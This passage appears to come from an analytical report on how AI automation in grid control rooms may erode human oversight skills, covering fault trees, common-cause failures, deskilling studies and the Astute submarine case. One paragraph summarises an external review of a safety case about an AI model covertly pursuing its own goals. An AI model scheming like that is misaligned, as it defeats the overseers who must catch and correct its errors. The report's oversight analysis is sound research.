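At the start, staff detect 80 percent of the two errors a year, so they miss 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 a year. After ten years, they detect 30 percent and miss 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 a year. If one in 20 undetected errors leads to the unacceptable blackout, the expected frequency of that blackout rises from once in 50 years to about once in 14.

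A better AI could offset this. If its serious errors fell from two a year to 0.57, staff who caught only 30 percent of them would again miss 0.4 a year. The argument for keeping human detection skills is therefore weaker if the AI is improving quickly. Even with a better AI, the control room would still be two dispatchers short when the AI stops.

A fault tree shows the logic of the threat model and which link deserves attention. But the calculation treats failures as random events with stable probabilities, and Leveson and Thomas object that neither software nor people behave that way. A software flaw can produce the same error every time the same conditions arise. Carlucci and colleagues add that fault trees need a clear triggering event, which may not exist when control is lost gradually, for example as control room staff lose their skills.

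STPA handles these cases better, but it doesn't estimate likelihood. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, treats ranking the results as an extension to the basic method. Different analysts can also draw different control structures and find different hazards, a limitation Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge in their own work. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They are the method's leading advocates, so readers may want to check the comparisons themselves.

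The two methods can be used together. Leveson helped certify TCAS in the early 1990s with a very large fault tree that included human and software behaviour, and the team could be thorough because it didn't require a probability for every event. A utility could likewise use STPA to find the paths to harm and calculate probabilities only for the links it has measured.

### Safeguards that fail together

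Suppose three people can stop a bad order before it reaches the network: a dispatcher who watches the AI, a colleague who approves its riskier orders, and an engineer who reviews the plan every hour. Each misses a bad order one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

But all three may have learned the job by watching the same AI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that their skills have faded so far that none of them would recognise the error. The probability that the order gets through is then:

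0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.051

That is about 5.1 percent, or 51 times the first estimate. This is a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness, and multiplying their failure rates does not account for it.

It also changes which safeguards the utility should choose. A fourth reviewer with the same training and one-in-ten failure rate would lower the figure only from 5.1 to 5.0 percent. Halving the chance of shared skill loss would lower it to 2.6 percent. A relay that works nine times out of ten and doesn't depend on anybody's skill would cut it to about 0.5 percent, provided that neither the AI nor an engineer who relies on the AI chose the relay's settings.

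Engineers have many times wrongly assumed that redundant hardware safeguards would fail independently. The blowout preventer on the Macondo oil well had redundant ways to stop a blowout, but Leveson and Thomas note that these shared a common cause of failure. Before the Challenger disaster, tests had shown that the space shuttle's O-ring seals were not independent of each other, but that finding never reached the database at the centre where NASA made the launch decision.

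Safeguards can also lose their independence after installation. Carlucci and colleagues found that routine variation in how people work can gradually erode it. In the control room, this could happen if the reviewing engineer began using the AI's summary to save time, and the drawing would still show two separate checks.

### Requirements

In STPA, the analyst turns each hazard into a requirement by reversing it. "Nobody can keep the network within its limits without the AI" becomes "Enough people can always keep the network within its limits without the AI". The analyst then uses the measurements to specify that at least eight available dispatchers must have passed an unaided 72-hour exercise and that a crew must be able to take over within 20 minutes.

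Leveson and Thomas would also record the assumption behind each requirement, how and when somebody will check it, and what happens if it proves false. For the control room, the record might read:

- **Assumption:** Eight able dispatchers are available at any time.
- **Check:** An unaided drill for every dispatcher once a year, and again after any major change to the AI or the network.
- **Action at 12 able dispatchers:** Start training replacements.
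- **Action below eight:** Bring in qualified staff from elsewhere and stop giving the AI more authority.

The utility should decide on these actions in advance, because managers under pressure tend to find reasons to dismiss a bad result. For the same reason, Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent group may need to do the checking. Some requirements, such as a ban on remote changes to relay settings, will apply to equipment or the vendor instead of staff. To choose which human skills to preserve, the utility must also compare costs and consequences.

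### When the numbers are guesses

The invented example includes an error rate, a detection rate and a chance of shared skill loss, but a real utility may know none of these at first. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to build a quantified model of losing control of AI because there was no accepted way to break the paths to that loss into measurable steps, no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of how likely an AI is to misbehave.

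Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure. If the AI makes between one and four serious errors a year and staff miss between 50 and 85 percent of them, then between 0.5 and 3.4 errors a year go undetected. That range is too wide for a utility to decide how much to spend. But some conclusions hold despite the uncertainty. For any constant AI error rate, 3.5 times as many errors go undetected when the share that staff miss rises from 20 to 70 percent.

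Drills can replace some guesses with counts, though small drills leave a lot of doubt. If staff find 3 of 10 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 7 to 65 percent. Finding 30 of 100 narrows the range to between 21 and 40 percent. Even a large drill covers only the kinds of error that its designers thought of.

Wide ranges don't help with a path that the analyst has left out. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that judged a catalyst inert in the 1970s and so gave it no chance of causing an accident. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years. After two explosions involving it at the company's plants, engineers there designed a new plant on the same assumption, and that plant also had a serious accident. Leveson and Thomas advise against using probability estimates to dismiss any hazard. No utility can prepare for everything, so a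 workable compromise is to use the estimates to decide what to work on first and keep the unlikely paths on the list.

### When the experts are already gone

A worse difficulty is that the experts needed to build the threat model may be the ones the organization lacks. Someone has to know how networks fail to write out the paths, and know the right answer to plant a convincing error. A team without that knowledge will probably list fewer dangers, and managers could mistake the shorter list for a sign that the system is safer.

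Some drills still work, because people don't need to be expert dispatchers to see that a simulated network has gone dark. Such a drill can show that the staff lack the skill, but they may not be able to say what went wrong or what to practise.

Outside reviewers can supply some of the missing knowledge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's published argument that one of its models couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers challenged the premise that a misaligned AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, which involved no stealth. But they lacked Google DeepMind's hazard analyses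 and didn't know which teams would use the model or for what.

A utility could give its reviewers more access. It could hire retired dispatchers, or borrow staff from a neighbouring network that still does the work by hand. Borrowing staff becomes harder if the neighbours adopt the same AI and lose the same skills. The vendor's engineers will understand the AI better than anyone, but they may never have run a network and they have a product to sell.

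The best time to build the model is while the experts are still there. In the example, that means year zero, when 27 people can say which alarms matter, which faults look alike and which written procedures nobody follows. They can also run drills to set a baseline for later results. The model will go out of date as the utility adds equipment and the vendor changes the AI, so a few people must remain skilled enough to revise it.

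For AI research that no human expert could have done, there may never have been a time when people had the expertise to oversee it. Analysts can still name the unacceptable loss, diagram who controls the system, and measure how long it takes to stop it, but they can't list diagnostic skills that nobody has ever had.

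## Do people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when AI does the work?

The evidence that AI can keep people from gaining a skill is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts lose one, and most of it comes from short studies outside infrastructure. In the hypothetical control room, the number of dispatchers who could run the network by hand fell from 27 to 6 in ten years. That could happen because dispatchers lost the skill (deskilling) or because the newcomers who replaced retiring staff never gained it (non-formation). To detect deskilling, researchers have to test the same people without AI before and after they start using it, while detecting non-formation requires comparing newcomers who learned the job with AI to newcomers who learned it without.

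### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most direct tests of deskilling come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the doctor looks. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may turn into cancer).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers roughly the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI. After that, the centres used the AI on some days but not others. The main comparison includes only examinations done without AI, and the detection rate in those fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

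Two other groups found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Okumura, Kudo and colleagues studied a centre with AI in half its examination rooms and compared 4,712 matched patients over three years (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025).

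| Study | When doctors worked without AI | What counted as a detection | Change in unaided detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | On AI-free days, while using AI on others | At least one adenoma | 28.4% to 22.4% (95% interval for the change: −10.5 to −1.6 points) |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | After the AI was gone | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% to 27.2% (not significant) |
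| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced doctors | After the AI was gone | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% to 36.3% (not significant) |
| Okumura and colleagues | In AI-free rooms, while other rooms had AI | At least one adenoma | No decline over time |

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Polish and Norwegian researchers both report an odds ratio, which is the odds of a detection after AI divided by the odds before, so 1 means no change. For the Polish doctors it was 0.69, with a 95 percent interval from 0.53 to 0.89. For the experienced Norwegians it was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The intervals overlap, and a true fall of three or four percentage points would fit both. By a rough calculation, if the true effect were the same, chance would produce a difference this large between the two studies about one time in 14.

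The two measures could also explain some of the difference. The Norwegian one excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the growths they missed may have been mostly too small for the Norwegian measure to count.

Something other than AI may have caused part of the fall in detection in Poland. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with longer lists may hurry, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that there are no figures for how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. Even with AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3 percent, lower than the doctors' unaided rate before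 AI was introduced, although chance could account for that gap. Budzyń and colleagues take this as a hint that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because the unaided doctors in them had got worse. Something else about the later period could also have lowered detection both with and without AI.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women in the study and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, though the men's drop is within the range of chance. People with an unusually high score in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next, whatever happens in between. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain the large falls at the two centres that started highest.

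If AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The Polish doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI, so they were still getting practice, and three months is very little time to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would be a lapse of attention. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect may fade once the AI is permanently removed, which would explain why they didn't see it. But Okumura and colleagues also studied a centre where AI was present in only some rooms, and detection without it did not fall there.

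The studies that found no loss also have a weakness, because doctors gain experience over time. That experience could hide a small loss over three years. It could also hide one among the seven less experienced Norwegians, who reached the last phase about 17 months after the first and should have improved anyway. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to tell much about any of the three.

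*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, seems right to treat the Polish result as a signal from a study whose design leaves room for other explanations. The studies together don't rule out a modest drop in unaided detection while doctors use AI part of the time, but they give no good evidence of a lasting loss. They also test only mild reliance on AI, since the doctors still steered the camera, watched the screen and made every decision. A dispatcher whose AI issues all the switching orders gets far less practice than those doctors did.

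### Learning a task with AI

Trainees may even benefit from the colonoscopy software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with the software later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. But the study compared only six doctors, and it used existing records instead of assigning the training at random.

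A randomised experiment in programming points the other way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. All of them used Python regularly but were new to Trio. Half had an AI assistant, while the others had only web search and documentation. Each engineer built two features and then took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, against 67 percent for the others, and was not significantly faster at building the features.

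The study had only 26 engineers in each group, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate is 0.74 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about 0.2 (small) to 1.3 (very large). Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reports that the gap was widest on debugging questions. Supervising AI-written code is similar to debugging, so the engineers who used AI fell furthest behind on the skill they would most need for oversight.

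*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In one, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and about half could use a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the chatbot solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the rest solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

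The researchers themselves found a flaw in that comparison. They had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the chatbot. They reran the experiment and screened people beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6 (71 against 77 percent), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a version with reading questions, the gap was 13 points, and people who had lost the AI did skip more.

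The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants were tested immediately afterwards. Their pay didn't depend on their answers, so they lost nothing by giving up. The experiments therefore show how people behave just after losing help, and a dispatcher in a blackout has better reasons to persist. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) cites a study with a longer follow-up, in which Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

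By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that AI helped students learn. The study gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although chance could explain a lead of that size (p = 0.068). More of the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and leaving out students who admitted this cuts the initial lead by nearly half. Nobody broke the rules during the test a week later.

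Differences in how long people spend on the work probably explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes fixed the time available, and both groups used almost all of it. Students with AI spent a smaller share of that time on writing and a larger share on reading and searching. People often finish early when they can. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, students on an online learning platform spent less time on maths problems that AI could easily solve. Their later scores on such problems fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well in exams. The losses were concentrated among those who finished fastest.

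Time can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers learning Trio saved little time and still learned less. But it matters in any workplace, because employers usually buy AI to save time. A utility that gives a trainee dispatcher an AI assistant is unlikely to let the trainee spend the saved hours studying the network.

Whether people learn from using AI at work may also depend on their experience. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. One possible reason is that senior lawyers can recognize what is good about a draft, while junior lawyers can't yet. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, AI would teach experienced workers more than novices, who have a greater need to learn.

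### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Whether people keep or gain skills seems to depend a great deal on what they ask the AI for. A trainee dispatcher who asks which breaker to close next can act on the answer without recalling anything, trying anything or discovering a mistake. If the trainee instead asks why closing one breaker would overload a particular line, they still have to work out what to do.

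Results in several experiments fit this account. Among the engineers learning Trio, those who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65 percent or higher on the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40, according to InfoQ. In the repeated fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65 percent of the final problems, and people who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. Undergraduates who had AI do the work for them wrote much better essays than the control group with its help. A week later, without it, their advantage had gone. (There were only about six such students, so their scores mean little by themselves.)

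In each case, however, the researchers randomly assigned access to AI but let people choose how to use it. Engineers who ask conceptual questions may already know more, or care more about learning. Data from Liu and colleagues show how large this problem can be. People who had a chatbot but reported never using it solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group, which had no chatbot. Leaving the chatbot unused would not have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though a short pretest had found no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of difference could explain the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

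Researchers can't easily fix this, because they can randomise what a tool offers but not what goes on in the user's head. Fan distinguishes between the two. One person can click through hints without thinking, and another can check every line of a full answer. None of the experiments Fan reviews randomised how much of the thinking people did for themselves.

Experiments that randomly assign the AI tool are still informative. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about a thousand high-school students. Students given a standard AI tutor scored 48 percent higher on maths practice but 17 percent lower on later unaided exams than students who had no AI. Students given the same model with instructions to offer hints instead of solutions did even better in practice, and their exam scores showed no detectable loss. Contractor and Reyes count six experiments, including this one,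 that steered some learners away from just taking answers. In four of them, those learners scored between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than learners using the same AI without the steering, but in the other two they did no better.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to change how much people relied on AI by varying how many points they gave up to use it. The 124 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. One group could give up a small number of points to have the AI reveal where one object went, a second had to give up nearly twice as many, and a third had no AI. After the AI was removed, all three groups placed more objects correctly per minute than at the start. The increase was 1.95 in the group that never had AI, 1.66 in the group that gave up more points per hint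 and 1.32 in the group that gave up fewer. This order fits the idea that easy help hinders learning, but the statistical evidence for it is weak, and the groups did not differ in accuracy.

Within the groups, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, according to a statistical model that Wu and colleagues fitted to the results. The number of times they asked did not predict improvement. The link with time spent working alone is again only an association, since people chose when to ask. If it is causal, trainees could use AI often and still learn, provided they tried each problem first.

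But refusing to give answers can go too far. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback on their work. The odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when they got direct suggestions as when they got only prompts to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with a prompt. A trainee who has never seen a cascading failure may need somebody to explain one before hints help.

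### Pilots and accountants

The AI experiments last minutes, or months at most, so we have to study people who worked with older automation to learn about the effects of years of use.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much of the flying the automation did. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks. Some lost track of the aircraft's position without the map display, and others struggled to decide on the next navigation step or recognise a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse on these tasks.

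Bainbridge expected both manual and mental skills to fade, and these pilots' mental skills seem to have faded more. That is worrying for the control room, where pressing the switch is easy but knowing which line to reconnect and whether to believe a sensor takes skill. But Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once and had no scores from before the automation, so they can't show how much skill any pilot had lost. Some may never have been good at these tasks.

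*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studies a firm that had for years used software to handle fixed-asset accounting, which tracks what a company's equipment is worth as it ages. When the firm gave up the software, its accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it. The paper describes a loop in which people who rely on the software pay less attention to what it does, stop maintaining their own skills and check its output less, which makes them rely on it more. Neither the accountants nor their managers had necessarily noticed this happening.

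This is the closest real case to the shift leader who switches off the AI and finds that nobody can take over. But it covers a single firm, and the researchers reconstructed events instead of testing people before and after. An accounting firm also has more time to relearn a task than a utility has before a transformer overheats. The loop may still work much the same way in both, because the software only has to be reliable enough that people stop checking it, even if it isn't intelligent.

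### What nobody has measured

Almost no multi-year studies have tested what operators of power grids, water systems or chemical plants can still do without AI as it takes over their decisions. The studies here cover doctors, students, programmers, pilots and accountants. A grid dispatcher's job resembles a pilot's in some ways and a programmer's in others, so these results suggest what to look for, but they can't be used to estimate how quickly the number of able dispatchers in the control room would fall from 27 to six.

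Fan observes that AI companies have data on millions of conversations but usually don't know what the users can do alone, while the experiments that test this have involved about a thousand people at most. How well people work with AI is a poor guide to how well they work without it. Wu and colleagues used people's puzzle scores from the AI phase to predict how they would do afterwards, and the predictions were too high for those who had used AI and too low for those who hadn't. A utility that judged its dispatchers by how smoothly the network ran with AI could likewise overestimate what they can do alone.

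Sánchez describes experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and in which bad advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. These experiments show that people miss an AI's errors, but not whether years of working with AI make them worse at catching them. The studies of skill loss and learning described above mostly tested whether people could do the task themselves. The code-reading and debugging questions on the Trio quiz come closer to testing whether people catch errors, but the engineers were not supervising an AI that had gone wrong. Doing a task and catching errors in it are separate abilities. A dispatcher who can run the network by hand might still approve a bad order because the AI is usually right. Another might notice that the AI's schedule overloads a line, despite being unable to draw up the schedule.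 A utility that tests only manual operation would therefore learn little about detection, the first of the four oversight tasks.

To settle the question, a study would have to start before utilities adopt the AI. Researchers would test dispatchers at several utilities on running the network and spotting planted errors, repeat both tests every year, and compare the results with those from utilities that still dispatch by hand. They would need to report results for newcomers and veterans separately, since the average could stay level while veterans kept their skills and newcomers never gained them. They would also have to keep the tests rare, because each unaided test gives dispatchers practice and would slow the skill loss being measured.

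## How fast can a field's expertise disappear, and can it be rebuilt?

A profession can run short of experts even if no one forgets anything, because experts retire and each replacement needs years of practice and usually someone to learn from. A break in training can therefore take a decade to cause a shortage. Countries have rebuilt lost expertise, but in the best-documented cases this took years and depended on help from people elsewhere who still had much of the skill.

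### The pipeline from trainee to expert to teacher

In a 2007 study of submarine design, RAND, an American research organisation, estimated that about 10 percent of the technical skills involved take ten years on the job to develop. Suppose a utility's dispatchers similarly need ten years to become experts. If the utility hires one trainee a year and everyone retires after 30 years, it has ten trainees and 20 experts.

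If the utility hires nobody for five years, it still has 20 experts at the end of year ten, because people already in training keep qualifying. The number then falls by one a year, to 15 in year 15, even though the utility has been hiring normally again for a decade by then. It stays at 15 until year 30 unless the utility takes on extra trainees, who will need teachers. If experts need five more years before they can teach well, the shortage of teachers starts in year 16, just when the utility needs more of them.

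When a utility hires too few trainees, its managers could count them and see a shortage of experts coming. But if AI does the work that trainees would have learned from, the utility can keep hiring one a year and still produce no experts. It is too early to see the full effect of either problem. An employer that stopped hiring juniors in 2023 because of AI would not run short of experts with ten years' experience until 2033. Anthropic's recent shift away from junior technical posts could be the start of such a shortage, or it could reverse in a year or two.

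### A model of skill loss

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to predict when people's loss of skill to AI becomes severe. *H* is human skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Skill changes over time as follows:

rate of change of *H* = *a*(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

The part before the minus sign is learning. People learn at rate *a*, but only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − *D*). They build on the skill they already have (*H*), and the small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no skill begin to learn. Learning slows as they approach mastery (1 − *H*). The part after the minus sign is forgetting, which happens at rate *b* and increases with delegation.

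If delegation stays fixed, skill settles where learning and forgetting balance. Leaving out ε and dividing both sides by *H* gives:

*a*(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) = *bD*

Solving for *H*:

*H* = 1 − (*b*/*a*) × *D*/(1 − *D*)

Suppose people forget a quarter as fast as they learn (*b*/*a* = 0.25). They keep a skill of 0.75 if they delegate half their work, about 0.42 if they delegate 70 percent, and none if they delegate 80 percent. Going from 50 to 60 percent delegation lowers their skill by 0.125, while going from 70 to 80 percent lowers it by about 0.42.

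In the full model, people also choose how much to delegate. They delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and when the people around them delegate. As their skill falls, the AI's lead grows and they delegate still more.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different levels of *K*, where 1 means the AI matches a human expert. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. They place the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill falls most steeply.

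Park and colleagues also tested mandatory practice, with *K* at 0.90. When people had to do 20 percent of tasks without AI, their skill settled at 0.305 instead of 0.159. That is 92 percent more, as the paper reports, but it is still less than a third of full skill and well below the 0.5 that the paper treats as resilient. The paper's claim that this much practice preserves "the majority of human capability" is therefore wrong. It took 40 percent practice to pass 0.5.

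### Problems with the threshold

Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis derived from a model, and there are good reasons to treat it as one. In the equations alone, skilled people who delegate little stay skilled until *K* reaches 1. The threshold is lower in the simulation because random variation pushes some people into heavy delegation earlier. The simulated people also start with a skill of about 0.8, so a threshold slightly above 0.8 may partly reflect where they started. Park and colleagues found that the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the learning rate, the forgetting rate and other settings, but they did not vary the starting skill in that check.

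Several of the forgetting rates are each based on a single observation. Park and colleagues take a 21 percent relative fall in unaided detection over 12 weeks from the Polish colonoscopy study and calculate a loss of about 2 percent a week. If doctors kept losing skill at that rate, about 65 percent would be gone after a year and 96 percent after three. Yet the Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms found no decline in three years. Park and colleagues also treat airline pilots' 38 percent failure rate on simulator tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill over 20 years, but the share of pilots who fail a test doesn't measure how much skill each has lost.

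In their largest test, Park and colleagues fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model accounts for about 95 percent of the variation in scores. The researchers had no data on how much mathematics pupils delegated to machines, so they used the share of the population that was online. With the fitted rates (*a* = 0.013 and *b* = 0.004), the steady-state formula gives a skill of zero once internet adoption passes 76 percent. Sweden reached 97 percent in 2022, so the model predicts that its pupils will eventually be unable to do any mathematics. That prediction is implausible, probably because being online is a poor measure of delegation.

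The close fit is also less impressive than it looks. The model uses a starting score for each country, and Park and colleagues don't count these among its three fitted parameters. Scores differ much more between countries than they have changed over time, so the starting scores could account for much of the fit. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data can't establish what caused the decline in scores.

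### How much practice is enough?

A practice floor is a minimum share of work that people must do without AI in order to keep a skill. Rearranging the steady-state formula gives its size for any target level of *H*:

practice floor = 1 ÷ (1 + (1 − *H*) × *a*/*b*)

The answer depends heavily on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. In the table, the ratio of 0.6 comes from Park and colleagues' baseline settings, and the other two are illustrative.

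| Forgetting rate ÷ learning rate | Practice needed to keep *H* at 0.5 | Practice needed to keep *H* at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 55% | 71% |

Under this formula, a 20 percent practice rule would leave people with skill of 0.8 at the lowest ratio and no skill at the other two. A utility therefore can't apply the paper's 20 percent figure to dispatchers without first measuring how fast they learn and forget. It also has to decide what they should practise, because the model treats all tasks as interchangeable. A dispatcher could do a fifth of the routine switching by hand for years and never practise restarting a dead network.

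### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues claim that after a decade of delegating to AI, a society would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They estimate that people starting from no skill would need about 2,000 time steps without AI to reach a skill level of 0.5. Solving their equation with their own rates gives about 92 steps. The longer estimate seems to assume that people keep learning as slowly as they do at the start, but in the model they learn faster as they gain skill. In a separate calculation, Park and colleagues get recovery times of 28 to 78 steps. At full delegation, people would lose 90 percent of their skill in about 77 steps, so the equations don't support the claim that rebuilding skill takes vastly longer than losing it.

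The real delay could still be longer, because the model leaves out teachers and assumes that everyone can relearn through practice alone, even after the last person who understood the work has died.

The model's useful lessons are qualitative. Each further cut in practice may do more damage than the last, and losing skill can lead to further loss, as it did at the accounting firm. A more reliable AI also gives people less unplanned practice. When Park and colleagues made the AI unavailable a quarter of the time, skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346. No utility would want an AI dispatcher that failed that often, but scheduled practice could have a similar effect without causing blackouts.

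### The Astute submarines

A whole industry can lose expertise during a long break in practice, as Britain's nuclear submarine industry did. When the government signed the contract for the Astute class in March 1997, almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard. Employment at the Barrow shipyard had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000, according to RAND's 2011 history of the programme. Most of those who left were craftsmen, but many designers and engineers had also retired or changed careers. Suppliers had left the industry too.

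The yard had filled the gap by building surface ships. That kept some people employed, but designing fairly simple ships did little to prepare them for designing a densely packed nuclear submarine. They were also using three-dimensional design software, which the Ministry of Defence had expected to save labour but few British designers knew how to use. Construction began with very few drawings complete, and workers later had to rip out and redo parts of the submarine.

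The ministry had lost much of its ability to oversee the work. It had cut its staff at the yard from 50 to four and left the contractor to manage the design, with no effective system to track progress. The scale of the problems became clear only in August 2002, more than five years after the contract, when the programme was over three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget.

In 2003 the ministry turned to Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of the company's experienced designers and managers helped, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest from the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, helped produce the detailed drawings and taught the yard newer construction methods. An Electric Boat employee eventually became the Astute project director. The ministry also rebuilt its own staff at the yard to more than 30 people.

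The navy commissioned HMS Astute in August 2010. By then, the estimated delay to the first boat was 57 months, and the contract was £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, above its original price. Lost expertise doesn't explain all of the delay and overrun. The shipyard changed owners three times in less than five years, the ministry handed design responsibility to a contractor that had never designed a submarine, and inflation was higher than the contract assumed. RAND criticizes both the ministry and the contractor for not allowing for the time and money needed to rebuild the skills, but it doesn't conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any cost.

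### Keeping a core team or rebuilding one

The United States could help because its submarine designers had kept working. By 2007 they faced a gap of their own, with no new class to design after the Virginia. RAND modelled two options for the country's two submarine yards. They could let their design teams shrink to fit the remaining work and rebuild them later, or keep extra designers and engineers through the gap. RAND assumed that the next design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work.

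| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Core team that minimises total cost | 800 people | 1,050 people |
| Cost of the extra staff during the gap | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Total cost, including the gap, if the yard keeps the team | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Total cost if the yard rebuilds the team | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Added design time if the yard rebuilds | About 3 years | About 7 years |

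At both yards, keeping a core team was cheaper than rebuilding one, though only by about 10 percent at Electric Boat. Rebuilding was harder at Newport News, partly because that yard would have less design work of other kinds and so would start with a smaller team.

These estimates come from a model, and much of the input came from the two yards, which would have received the money for the extra staff. But RAND may have underestimated the cost of rebuilding, because it assumed that a yard could always rebuild its team, however small it became, and that a 1 percent delay would add 1 percent to design cost. On the Astute, the schedule overran by 84 percent and design cost rose by 112 percent.

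A core team also needs suitable work. Both yards believed that designers who spent more than a year supporting existing submarines began to lose their proficiency at designing new ones, even though the two jobs use similar skills. A utility that expects dispatchers to keep their skills by supervising an AI may have the same problem. Schank, Arena and colleagues (2007), in *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines*, suggest developing the Virginia design further or producing designs that may never be built, but they doubt that either would preserve skills as well as work on a new class. They prefer to start the next real design early and spread it over 20 years. In RAND's model this cost 17 to 22 percent less than the 15-year schedule, although the design might be out of date by the time the first submarine went to sea.

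### Fogbank

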